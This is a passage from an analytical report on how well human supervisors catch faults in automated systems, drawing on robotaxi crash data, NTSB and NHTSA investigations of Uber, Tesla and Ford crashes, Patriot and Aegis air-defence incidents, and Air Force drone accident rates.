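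Paid miles also leave out test drives and trips between passengers, while the crash reports include crashes during both, so the crash rates for monitored cars are too high. Tesla may define driverless mileage differently. It rose from 380,000 miles in July to about 1 million in early September and nearly 2 million by the end of that month. Either the fleet grew very quickly or Tesla began to count more kinds of driving.

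Driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead argues from these counts that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles driven, but the mileage figures suggest that crashes per mile fell. If driverless cars had covered about 500,000 miles by the end of July, they had 18 crashes per million miles up to then and 10 per million in August and September. The drop is weak evidence of improvement, because with a constant crash rate, at least nine of the 24 crashes would fall in the first quarter of the miles about 12% of the time.

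### What else changed when the monitors left

The software is probably the most important difference between the monitored and driverless miles, since most monitored miles date from 2025 and early 2026 and most driverless miles from August and September 2026. Tesla also expanded from Austin to Dallas, Houston and three Florida cities, and began using the Cybercab alongside the Model Y.

Tesla also chose when to have a person on board. AGI Friday notes that the company put employees in the driver's seat for trips that used highways, and sometimes in doubtful weather, so the monitored cars may have had harder trips. The "with monitor" group also mixes monitors in the driver's seat with monitors in the passenger seat, who have no steering wheel or pedals and may therefore have a much higher *q*.

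Many of the crashes were also beyond any supervisor's control. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* found that most of the 17 weren't the automation's fault. Such crashes add about the same amount to the crash rates with and without a monitor, which makes a monitor look less useful.

For example, suppose other road users cause 8 crashes per million miles whether or not a monitor is present. The old software would cause another 10 if nobody intervened, but monitors prevent 8 of those, so the monitored cars have 10 crashes per million miles. The newer software causes only 4, but the driverless cars have no monitor to prevent them, so they have 12. The totals are close even though *q* was 20%. If the software in both periods would have caused 4 crashes per million miles without a monitor, the same totals would mean that monitors prevented only 2 of the 4,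 so *q* was 50%.

Comparing similar faults would be more informative, and Tesla's reports contain one rough pair. In September 2025, a monitored car in Austin turned into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. In May 2026, a car in Dallas did the same at 5 mph. The Dallas crash seems to have been driverless, since Motorhead's count for May matches the May total in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The monitor in Austin didn't prevent the crash, but one pair can't show how often monitors do, and crashes that monitors prevent don't appear in the reports.

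The Dallas crash also counts against a claim that Tesla made in July. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, told investors that any reported incidents involved others hitting its stationary cars. The Dallas car drove into a chain, which doesn't fit that description, though Tesla could reasonably say that the crash wasn't notable.

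### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

EVXL calculated that Tesla's monitored robotaxis crashed about four times as often as Tesla estimates its drivers do, and at nearly nine times the rate of police-recorded crashes among US drivers. The second comparison is especially unfair because the 14 robotaxi crashes included two in which a car backed into a fixed object, at 1 mph and 2 mph, and few people would call the police about either.

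Injury labels can also mislead. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report of a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. A rider later said they had sought medical care, so the incident appears in the federal data as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalisation. If a human driver had hit the same pothole, the incident would probably never appear in any crash database.

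In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this problem by reading the description of each driverless crash and judging what type of crash it was and whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They then compared the rate of police-reportable crashes per million miles for driverless Waymo cars with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo supplied its mileage, and the Federal Highway Administration supplied regional mileage.

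Only 22% of the crashes involving Level 4 cars were reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

The main weakness is that coders had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. Companies write the descriptions and could make a crash sound less serious than it was. But to erase the 68% difference, the coders would have had to miss about two out of every three reportable crashes, which seems unlikely. The study may also understate Waymo's advantage, because real drivers often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would, which makes the human rate too low.

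The comparison could also be skewed because people in the same city may use other streets or drive at other hours. Rear-end crashes allow a rough check. Being hit from behind depends largely on the driver behind, so part of the 40% reduction in these crashes may reflect easier driving conditions or strict coding. If all of it did, and the same bias affected every type of crash, Waymo's overall rate would still be about 47% below the human rate (0.32 / 0.60 ≈ 0.53). That correction is probably too large, since a car that brakes smoothly gives the driver behind more time to react.

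The result is good evidence that Waymo's current cars have fewer crashes than human drivers even without a monitor, but it doesn't measure what a monitor would add. About a third of the reportable Level 4 crashes happened in cars that weren't driverless, but calculating a crash rate for those cars requires their mileage. Teoh and colleagues also limit their findings to the driverless cars they studied, so the result doesn't apply to Tesla.

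Applying their 22% to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes would leave about five reportable ones, or 2.5 per million miles, with an interval of 0.8 to 5.8. The national rate for human drivers is about 2, so Tesla's driverless cars could be safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous. The 22% is also an average across Level 4 fleets, and Tesla's own share could differ. Reading all of Tesla's reports would quickly establish its share, but doing the same for the whole industry is hard. Wiacek (2026) had 1,493 crashes to analyse for NHTSA in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, and Teoh and colleagues say that coding descriptions by hand can't continue as fleets grow.

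### Help from a distance

A driverless car may still have a remote human supervisor, so removing the safety monitor doesn't always make *q* equal to 1. Depending on the company, the supervisor may only assist, for example by answering a query from the car or suggesting a route, or may also drive the car remotely.

Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the car, which can reject their guidance, with one exception. A specially trained employee can prompt a stuck car to move out of a lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but Waymo says nobody has used this function outside training. Tesla told lawmakers that its operators may drive a car remotely if they stay under 10 mph, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). Tesla said this lets an operator move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder.

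Tesla's remote drivers have had at least five crashes. Electrek describes the first three:

- In July 2025, a car in Austin wouldn't move forward and its monitor asked for support. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, a remote driver was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

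Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, reported two more in October. In four of the five, according to Motorhead, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the remote driver took over. Those four crashes mostly belong under *h*, since a stopped car was in no immediate danger of hitting a fence or a tree stump. (A car stuck in a live traffic lane is a hazard, so leaving it there wouldn't always have been safer.)

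Each of the first two cars also had a safety monitor on board, who didn't prevent the crash. A second supervisor may add little protection if each assumes the other is in control, or if the one who can see the curb can't quickly stop the one who is steering.

Electrek notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. This doesn't measure how well remote drivers perform, because successful takeovers don't produce crash reports. Five crashes would be a failure rate of one in ten if Tesla's operators had moved stuck cars 50 times, but one in a thousand if they had done it 5,000 times. Electrek acknowledges that nobody can calculate the rate, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over.

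In its reports, Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, and in two of them it didn't mark a remote operator in the driver-type field. An analyst who used only those fields would count some of the humans' mistakes as machine faults, making *a* too high and *h* too low.

Among more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, Motorhead found none in which a remote driver was in control. This is expected if the companies don't drive cars remotely. It doesn't show that remote advice is harmless, because an adviser could contribute to a crash by wrongly telling a car that a lane is open.

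Remote driving is hard partly because the video and control signals are delayed. In half a second, a car travels about 7 feet at 10 mph and nearly 50 feet at 65 mph. Tesla's speed limit keeps the effect of the delay small, but a remote driver also has a restricted view and can't feel the car start to climb a curb. The crashes with the curb and the stump suggest that these limitations matter even at walking or jogging speed.

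### How many cars one person can help

Remote supervision saves money only if one person can serve several cars. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can serve the fan-out. In its simplest form, it is one plus the ratio of the time a machine can work without attention to the time each request for help takes. If a car drives for 100 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes, one person could in theory serve 51 cars.

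That calculation assumes the requests never overlap. In practice, two cars may need help at the same time, so one has to wait. The table uses a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random and the time to answer them varies around two minutes.

| Cars per person | Share of the person's time spent helping | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
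| 10 | 20% | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 25 | 50% | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 8 minutes |

A company can shorten these waits by having a team answer requests from the whole fleet, since the team members are unlikely to all be busy at once. The benefit disappears if many cars need help for the same reason. For example, a power cut that turns off the traffic lights could leave half the fleet needing help within a few minutes, far more cars than a team sized for an ordinary day could handle.

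The length of the wait matters less if the car has already stopped somewhere safe, which is why one person can help many Level 4 cars. That doesn't mean one person can supervise many cars that depend on someone to notice their faults. Suppose a person watches ten video feeds one at a time, giving each an equal share of their attention, and a dangerous fault lasts one second. They would be looking at the right feed for only about a tenth of such faults, so *q* would be about 90% even if they recognised every fault they saw and could correct it instantly.

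## What accident investigations found

Investigators can sometimes tell whether a supervisor never looked or looked and misunderstood, because modern cars record what their sensors detected and where the driver's eyes were. Crash counts don't include this information. In the United States, the most detailed reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't make regulations.

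### Tempe, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, with an operator behind the wheel as safety monitor. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) provides the timeline, based on the car's records and video of the operator.

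| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Reaches 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software labels her a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
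| 1.5 | The label is "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle", fully in the car's path. The software registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

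The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg in time. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it relabeled her, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lane. Uber hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators occasionally encountered such people and their training covered them.

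Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms, and so that the operator could take over if the danger was real. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, so an operator who hadn't already seen Herzberg couldn't know to take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it couldn't, so the car did little to reduce the force of the impact.

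The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at the speed limit. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking. That is enough time for most people who are already watching the road, but not every operator would have managed it.

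Five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Both companies had reason to present their technology favourably, and Volvo's simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test the same car model also avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed.

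The operator had completed the route 73 times and had little recent experience of the car driving into anything. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Koopman expects supervisors to do worst in this situation, where faults are too rare to keep them alert but still common enough that they can't be ignored.

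The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The failures happened in nearly the reverse order. Uber removed the backups, then the software misjudged Herzberg's path, and then the operator missed the last chance to correct the error.

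### Mountain View and the two BlueCruise crashes

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The NTSB reported in 2020 that about six seconds before the crash, the car had steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit. With no vehicle ahead, it sped up from 62 to 71 mph. The car gave no collision warning, and neither it nor the driver braked. The driver had probably been playing a game on his phone.

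The driver had told his family that Autopilot steered towards that same barrier, but knowing about a fault doesn't help someone who has lost track of where they are.

The two more recent crashes involved BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. In San Antonio in February 2024 and in Philadelphia a week later, Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night at over 70 mph, killing three people in all. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered. The NTSB's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, appeared in March 2026.

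The failure was partly a design choice. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because at long range they can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for a bridge is dangerous too. That left only emergency braking, and Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect that system to react in such conditions. The owner's manual says that the cruise control isn't a collision-avoidance system but doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who had seen the car slow for moving traffic hundreds of times would have had little reason to expect that it wouldn't slow for a stationary car.

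In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of either at most 0.4 seconds or about one second (the NTSB gives both figures). The road was straight, and the stopped Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it.

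Throughout those five seconds, Ford's monitoring system rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds would never get a warning, despite looking away 96% of the time.

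In Philadelphia, the system rated the driver as attentive with high confidence because her eyes pointed at the windshield. A picture taken two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel, in line with the road. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. The car was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At that speed, the stopped car could have been visible for about five seconds, or less if the car in front blocked the view before swerving. At 45 mph, it would have been visible for nearly eight seconds.

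| Crash | What the machine did wrong | Time available to a watchful driver | Where the driver's attention probably was | Warning of the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Misjudged a pedestrian's path | 2 to 4 seconds to start braking | Television show on a phone | 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Mountain View | Steered towards a barrier | About 6 seconds from the start of the error | Game on a phone | None |
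| San Antonio | Ignored a stopped car | About 12 seconds in view | Navigation screen | None known |
| Philadelphia | Ignored a stopped car | Up to 5 seconds in view | Phone, while drunk | In the last 0.2 seconds, if at all |

The first three drivers failed at the noticing stage. The Philadelphia driver is harder to classify because she was looking in the right direction, and investigators can't separate the effects of the phone, the alcohol and her trust in the car. None of the four clearly matches the drivers in Victor's test-track experiment, who watched an obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. Such crashes may also happen on real roads, but this would be hard to prove because a camera can show where drivers looked but not what they expected.

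The NTSB attributed all four crashes partly to complacency or overreliance on the automation. The evidence for this is strongest in Tempe, where the video covers the whole trip. It is weaker in the other three, because people also use phones and navigation screens in cars that don't steer themselves. Showing that the automation made these drivers look away for longer requires a comparison with their manual driving. The camera studies attempted that comparison, but a crash report can't provide it.

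The NTSB based its 2026 recommendations on the two Ford crashes. It asked Ford to make its system add up short glances over a longer period and distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight. It also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and crash recording in all new cars with partial automation. NHTSA's defects office opened its own investigation after the crashes, according to WardsAuto.

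### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

NHTSA had already studied a much larger group. In April 2024 it closed a defect investigation that had reviewed 956 reported crashes of Teslas with Autopilot. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the records were too thin. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard
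- 145 in which the car left the road in low grip, for example in the wet
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver had switched off the steering by accident

In 59 crashes, NHTSA judged that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Drivers in takeover experiments took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, so most drivers who were watching should have had time to react. Kahn and colleagues report that foreseeable driver misuse apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes among those NHTSA reviewed. The agency concluded that Autopilot's design didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged.

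This is a case series, a collection of failures with no comparison group, so it can't show how often drivers miss a hazard that is visible for five seconds. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 faults that are visible for at least five seconds, and drivers miss 1% of them. It also has 20 sudden faults, and drivers miss half. Each kind would cause ten crashes, so half of all crashes would involve a hazard that was visible for at least five seconds, even though drivers caught 99% of such hazards. NHTSA's figures are good evidence that drivers sometimes miss these hazards and that better monitoring might prevent some of those failures. Dividing 59 by 956 would give a meaningless number, because many records were too poor to show how long the hazard had been visible.

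Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts through a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation, this time into whether the update was adequate. Kahn and colleagues note that owners could opt out of some of the safety features the update added.

### Full Self-Driving: pressing the pedal and failing to press it

NHTSA's investigations of Full Self-Driving have not produced a comparable body of findings. In October 2024 the agency began investigating four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The 2025 investigation that included the six red-light crashes covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). NHTSA was also looking into whether Tesla had reported crashes promptly. Over a decade it had opened 46 special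 investigations of individual crashes in which Teslas were using driver assistance or self-driving technology. The agency opens an investigation when it suspects a problem, so these numbers don't measure the rate of defects.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described filings that record one of the two systems as engaged. "Engaged" means that the software was on, not that it made a mistake.

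On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove across a lawn at high speed and into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that he had been using the automated driving feature, and early headlines repeated his account. In July, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator.

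This crash belongs under *h*, the failures that the supervisor causes, unless he was reacting to a mistake by the software. Why he pressed the pedal matters for prevention. Drivers of ordinary cars also press the wrong pedal, so blaming supervised driving would require evidence that this happens more often when people's feet have been idle for most of the trip. A single crash can't provide that evidence. A database that records only whether the software was engaged may also count this crash as a failure of the machine.

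*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 that killed the drivers of Teslas stopped on freeways. Both drivers may have failed to press the same pedal. In Florida, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane, and one truck knocked it into another. In Mesa, Arizona, the other car stopped shortly after 3 a.m., and a pickup hit it from behind. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged and that the cars were at a standstill, but the company redacted its account of what happened.

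If the software stopped these cars for no reason, that was a machine fault, and the drivers should have corrected it by accelerating or steering to the shoulder. But Level 2 systems may also stop a car when the driver doesn't respond to warnings, as UN Regulation 171 requires in the countries that apply it. In that case, the first failure could have been a driver falling asleep or becoming ill. Without Tesla's account, outsiders can't tell which happened, or how long either driver had to get the car moving again.

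### Patriot and Aegis

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The battery also got no reply when it queried the jet's identification equipment, which had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

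The inquiry found that the crew had been trained mainly to recognise threats, not to spot false alarms. The battery's communications were also poor, so the crew had little outside information to check the classification against. Had they waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew showed automation bias, but it was hard to avoid because they lacked access to most of the evidence that the classification was wrong.

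In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, reconstructs the launch in *Army of None* (2018). The system showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. On paper, humans were in the loop for the first shooting, but the crew approved a wrong classification. Humans were supposedly on the loop for the second, but the crew didn't realise that readying the launchers would let the battery fire.

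A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended more human control.

The Navy's Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system, can also fire automatically. Kahn and colleagues attribute the Army's bias towards the system and the Navy's bias towards the human more to training, doctrine and procedures than to the technology. According to Scharre, Aegis crews decide in advance which kinds of target the system may engage by itself, but normally a person decides whether to fire after the system detects a target.

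That practice has its own failures. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported it descending towards them as if to attack. Because people overrode correct data, the deaths belong under *h* by this report's definitions. Giving the supervisor more control can therefore replace one kind of failure with the other, and the Patriot and Aegis cases are too few and too different to show which kind is more common.

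### The strike on Minab

Much less is known about supervision in the most recent military case. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the war on Iran that began in February 2026. Palantir's Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI for the school strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

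The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The public record doesn't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, who approved it, or what that person could check. This can't be inferred from the pace of the campaign either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel for weeks beforehand. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer using the same files would probably have made the same mistake.

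### Why investigations don't give rates

Investigators start from failures, so they almost never see the faults that a supervisor caught. In San Antonio, another driver changed lanes to avoid the stopped Honda shortly before the Ford hit it, and investigators heard about her escape only because of the crash that followed. If a BlueCruise driver had noticed the Honda and changed lanes, nobody would have written a report, and that success is exactly what an estimate of *q* needs. (Air Force reports on accidents with MQ-9 drones have the same gap.)

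The list of failures is incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. The data its cars sent back didn't show whether the airbags had deployed. Ford filed 35 reports of crashes involving its Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, but the number it should have filed is unknown.

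Investigators choose severe or novel crashes, which tend to involve striking behaviour such as watching television at the wheel. A collection of their reports can make supervisors look more reckless than they usually are, and can hide the more ordinary cases where people were trying to pay attention but still missed something.

Blaming a person for a system over which they had limited control also distorts the record. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

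The idea doesn't excuse every supervisor. The Tempe operator could have put her phone away. The Philadelphia driver chose to drive drunk and was charged with homicide while driving under the influence, according to Newsday. Official investigators don't always blame the person first, either. The NTSB says it doesn't assign blame, and its finding on the Mountain View crash began with Autopilot steering out of the lane. But courts, companies and the people who keep crash databases often want a single cause, and the person at the controls is the easiest one to name.

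Most of these crashes required both a machine fault and a supervisor who missed it, so assigning them a single cause makes little sense. Because both were necessary, the formula multiplies *a* by *q*, and halving either one would halve the number of such crashes. It is therefore wrong to say that the driver caused 90% of them and the machine 10%. If an analyst records them all as driver error, the machine's fault rate will look lower than it is, and the company will have less reason to fix the faults that the next supervisor has to catch.

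## Drones supervised from the ground

The US Air Force records its drones' flight hours and serious accidents, so their failure rate is easier to calculate than that of supervised cars. But the rate is hard to interpret, because a drone's crew sometimes flies the aircraft, sometimes only watches it, and sometimes can't communicate with it.

### Sharing control with a Reaper

Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) describes the Air Force's main armed drone, which stays in the air for many hours and carries out surveillance and strikes. The Reaper replaced the smaller MQ-1 Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018. A pilot and a sensor operator, who aims the cameras, control it from a ground station.

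Two crews normally share each flight. A crew at the airfield handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, then hands the aircraft to a mission crew, who may be on another continent and use a satellite link. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) describes a Predator flight in March 2013 on which a crew in Afghanistan handed over to one in Fargo, North Dakota, about 25 minutes after take-off.

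The satellite link adds a delay. A command sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit travels about 45,000 miles, which takes a quarter of a second. The picture takes as long to come back, so the pilot sees the effect of a command at least half a second after giving it. At 200 mph, the aircraft covers nearly 150 feet in that time. The delay hardly matters at 20,000 feet but matters a great deal just above a runway, which is a good reason to keep a crew at the airfield.

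For most of a Reaper's flight, an autopilot holds the height, speed and course while the crew supervises. The pilot can also switch the autopilot off and fly by hand. The Reaper's accident rate therefore covers both human-supervised automated flight and remote manual flight.

If the link drops, the aircraft follows instructions the crew loaded in advance, such as a route back towards the airfield. Until the link returns, the crew can't correct anything, so *q* is 1 for any fault the aircraft can't handle alone. Suppose a crew misses 5% of faults while connected and the link is down for 2% of the flight. If faults and link failures are unrelated, *q* rises only to 6.9%. But if the link is down during 30% of faults, because the same electrical failure often causes both, *q* is about 34%.

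In the 2013 Predator crash, the two occurred together. A weather technician had advised the crew to leave the area by 10:00 because of an approaching front. But a base that expected an attack asked for support, so the crew and the technician agreed to stay up to 30 minutes longer. The crew turned for home at 10:28, the aircraft flew into cloud at 10:35, and the link failed at 10:39. By then, no supervisor could have saved the aircraft. Investigators concluded that lightning had damaged its circuits, which cut the link and brought the aircraft down.

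The operator of a small commercial drone usually has less to do. Software flies a route the operator drew on a map, while the operator monitors the drone's position, battery and signal strength. The operator can typically tell the drone to hover, return or land, and if the link fails, the drone does one of these by itself. Because the commands are simple, a company can put one person in charge of several drones. That person spends most of the time waiting for an alert and can look closely at only one drone at a time.

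### The accident rate since the Predator

In the five fiscal years to September 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann take these rates from a 2008 study by Tvaryanas and Thompson and add the hours each type flew, so readers can calculate how many aircraft were lost.

| Aircraft | Hours flown in the five years | Lost per 100,000 hours | Approximate number lost | 95% interval for the rate |
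|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 123,000 | 14.2 | 17 or 18 | 8 to 23 |
| U-2 | 65,000 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.4 to 11 |
| A-10 | 582,000 | 1.6 | 9 | 0.7 to 2.9 |

The U-2's rate is based on two aircraft, so "nearly five times as many" is a very rough comparison. The gap between the Predator and the A-10 is too large to be due to chance.

Jaussi and Hoffmann also argue that the comparison is unfair to the Predator because it had flown only about 17,000 hours when the period began, while the A-10 had flown 3.8 million. New types of aircraft tend to crash more often until engineers have fixed the early defects and crews have learned how the aircraft behaves. They propose comparing aircraft at the same stage of service, from the first 100,000 flight hours to about 1.1 million. The Pentagon's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft took a similar view. The plan said that drones had historically had 10 to 100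 times as many mishaps per hour as crewed military aircraft, but that their record was by then tracking that of crewed aircraft in their early years.

Comparing the Predator with the early F-16 is a fair way to judge the people who developed the drones. It is less useful for judging risk, because the F-16's poor record in the 1970s and 1980s did not make the Predator any safer for people on the ground. The early F-16 is also a lenient standard for an aircraft whose designers could draw on another two decades of engineering.

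The rate has fallen considerably since then. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) gives 3.58 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours for unmanned aircraft in fiscal 2016 and 2.91 in fiscal 2023, when crewed aircraft had 1.18. The 2023 drone rate, one mishap every 34,000 hours, was about two and a half times the crewed rate. If that drone rate reflects the nine mishaps the Air Force Safety Center lists for 2023, its 95% interval is 1.3 to 5.5, which barely excludes the crewed rate.

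These rates aren't directly comparable with the 14.2, which counts lost aircraft. A Class A mishap can leave the aircraft repairable, so a Class A rate is normally higher than a loss rate for the same fleet. The improvement since 2005 is therefore probably somewhat greater than the difference between the figures. The definition also affects the comparison with crewed aircraft, because damage to one engine of an expensive fighter can exceed the cost threshold, which was $2 million in 2017 and is now $2.5 million. Counting destroyed aircraft would compare drones and crewed aircraft more evenly.

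News reports often read trends into the yearly counts. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), from Military.com, reports an overall increase since a low in 2018. The Safety Center counted three unmanned Class A mishaps that year, six in each of the next three years, four in 2022, nine in 2023, seven in 2024, and three in 2025 by early August. Starting from the lowest year makes almost any later record look like an increase. If the drones flew the same hours each year and averaged six mishaps, counts between three and nine would be normal. The longer record suggests a decrease, since the Air Force had 87 such mishaps in about a decade and roughly half of them came before 2018.

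The 2026 figures are preliminary and cover crewed and unmanned aircraft together. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* reports 11 Class A mishaps by late May, which gave the Air Force its lowest rate of the decade. In 2025 it had its fewest Class A mishaps in ten years. These totals don't show whether drones shared in the improvement.

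### Keeping combat losses apart

The Safety Center leaves out Class A mishaps that an enemy caused directly. This exclusion has a large effect on the 2026 record. The Washington Times (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service count of 28 Reapers lost in the war on Iran, and also reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down 17 drones over nine years. As of late May, the Air Force had counted 14 destroyed aircraft of all types for 2026, so its figure can't include all 28 Reapers.

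Adding the 28 to the nine mishaps of 2023, over that year's flying hours, would raise the drones' rate from 2.9 to about 12 per 100,000 hours, close to the Predator's rate 20 years earlier. Yet the crews and the software would be no worse. The higher rate would mostly measure Iranian air defences and the willingness of commanders to send a slow aircraft within their range. (That willingness is reasonable, since nobody is on board.)

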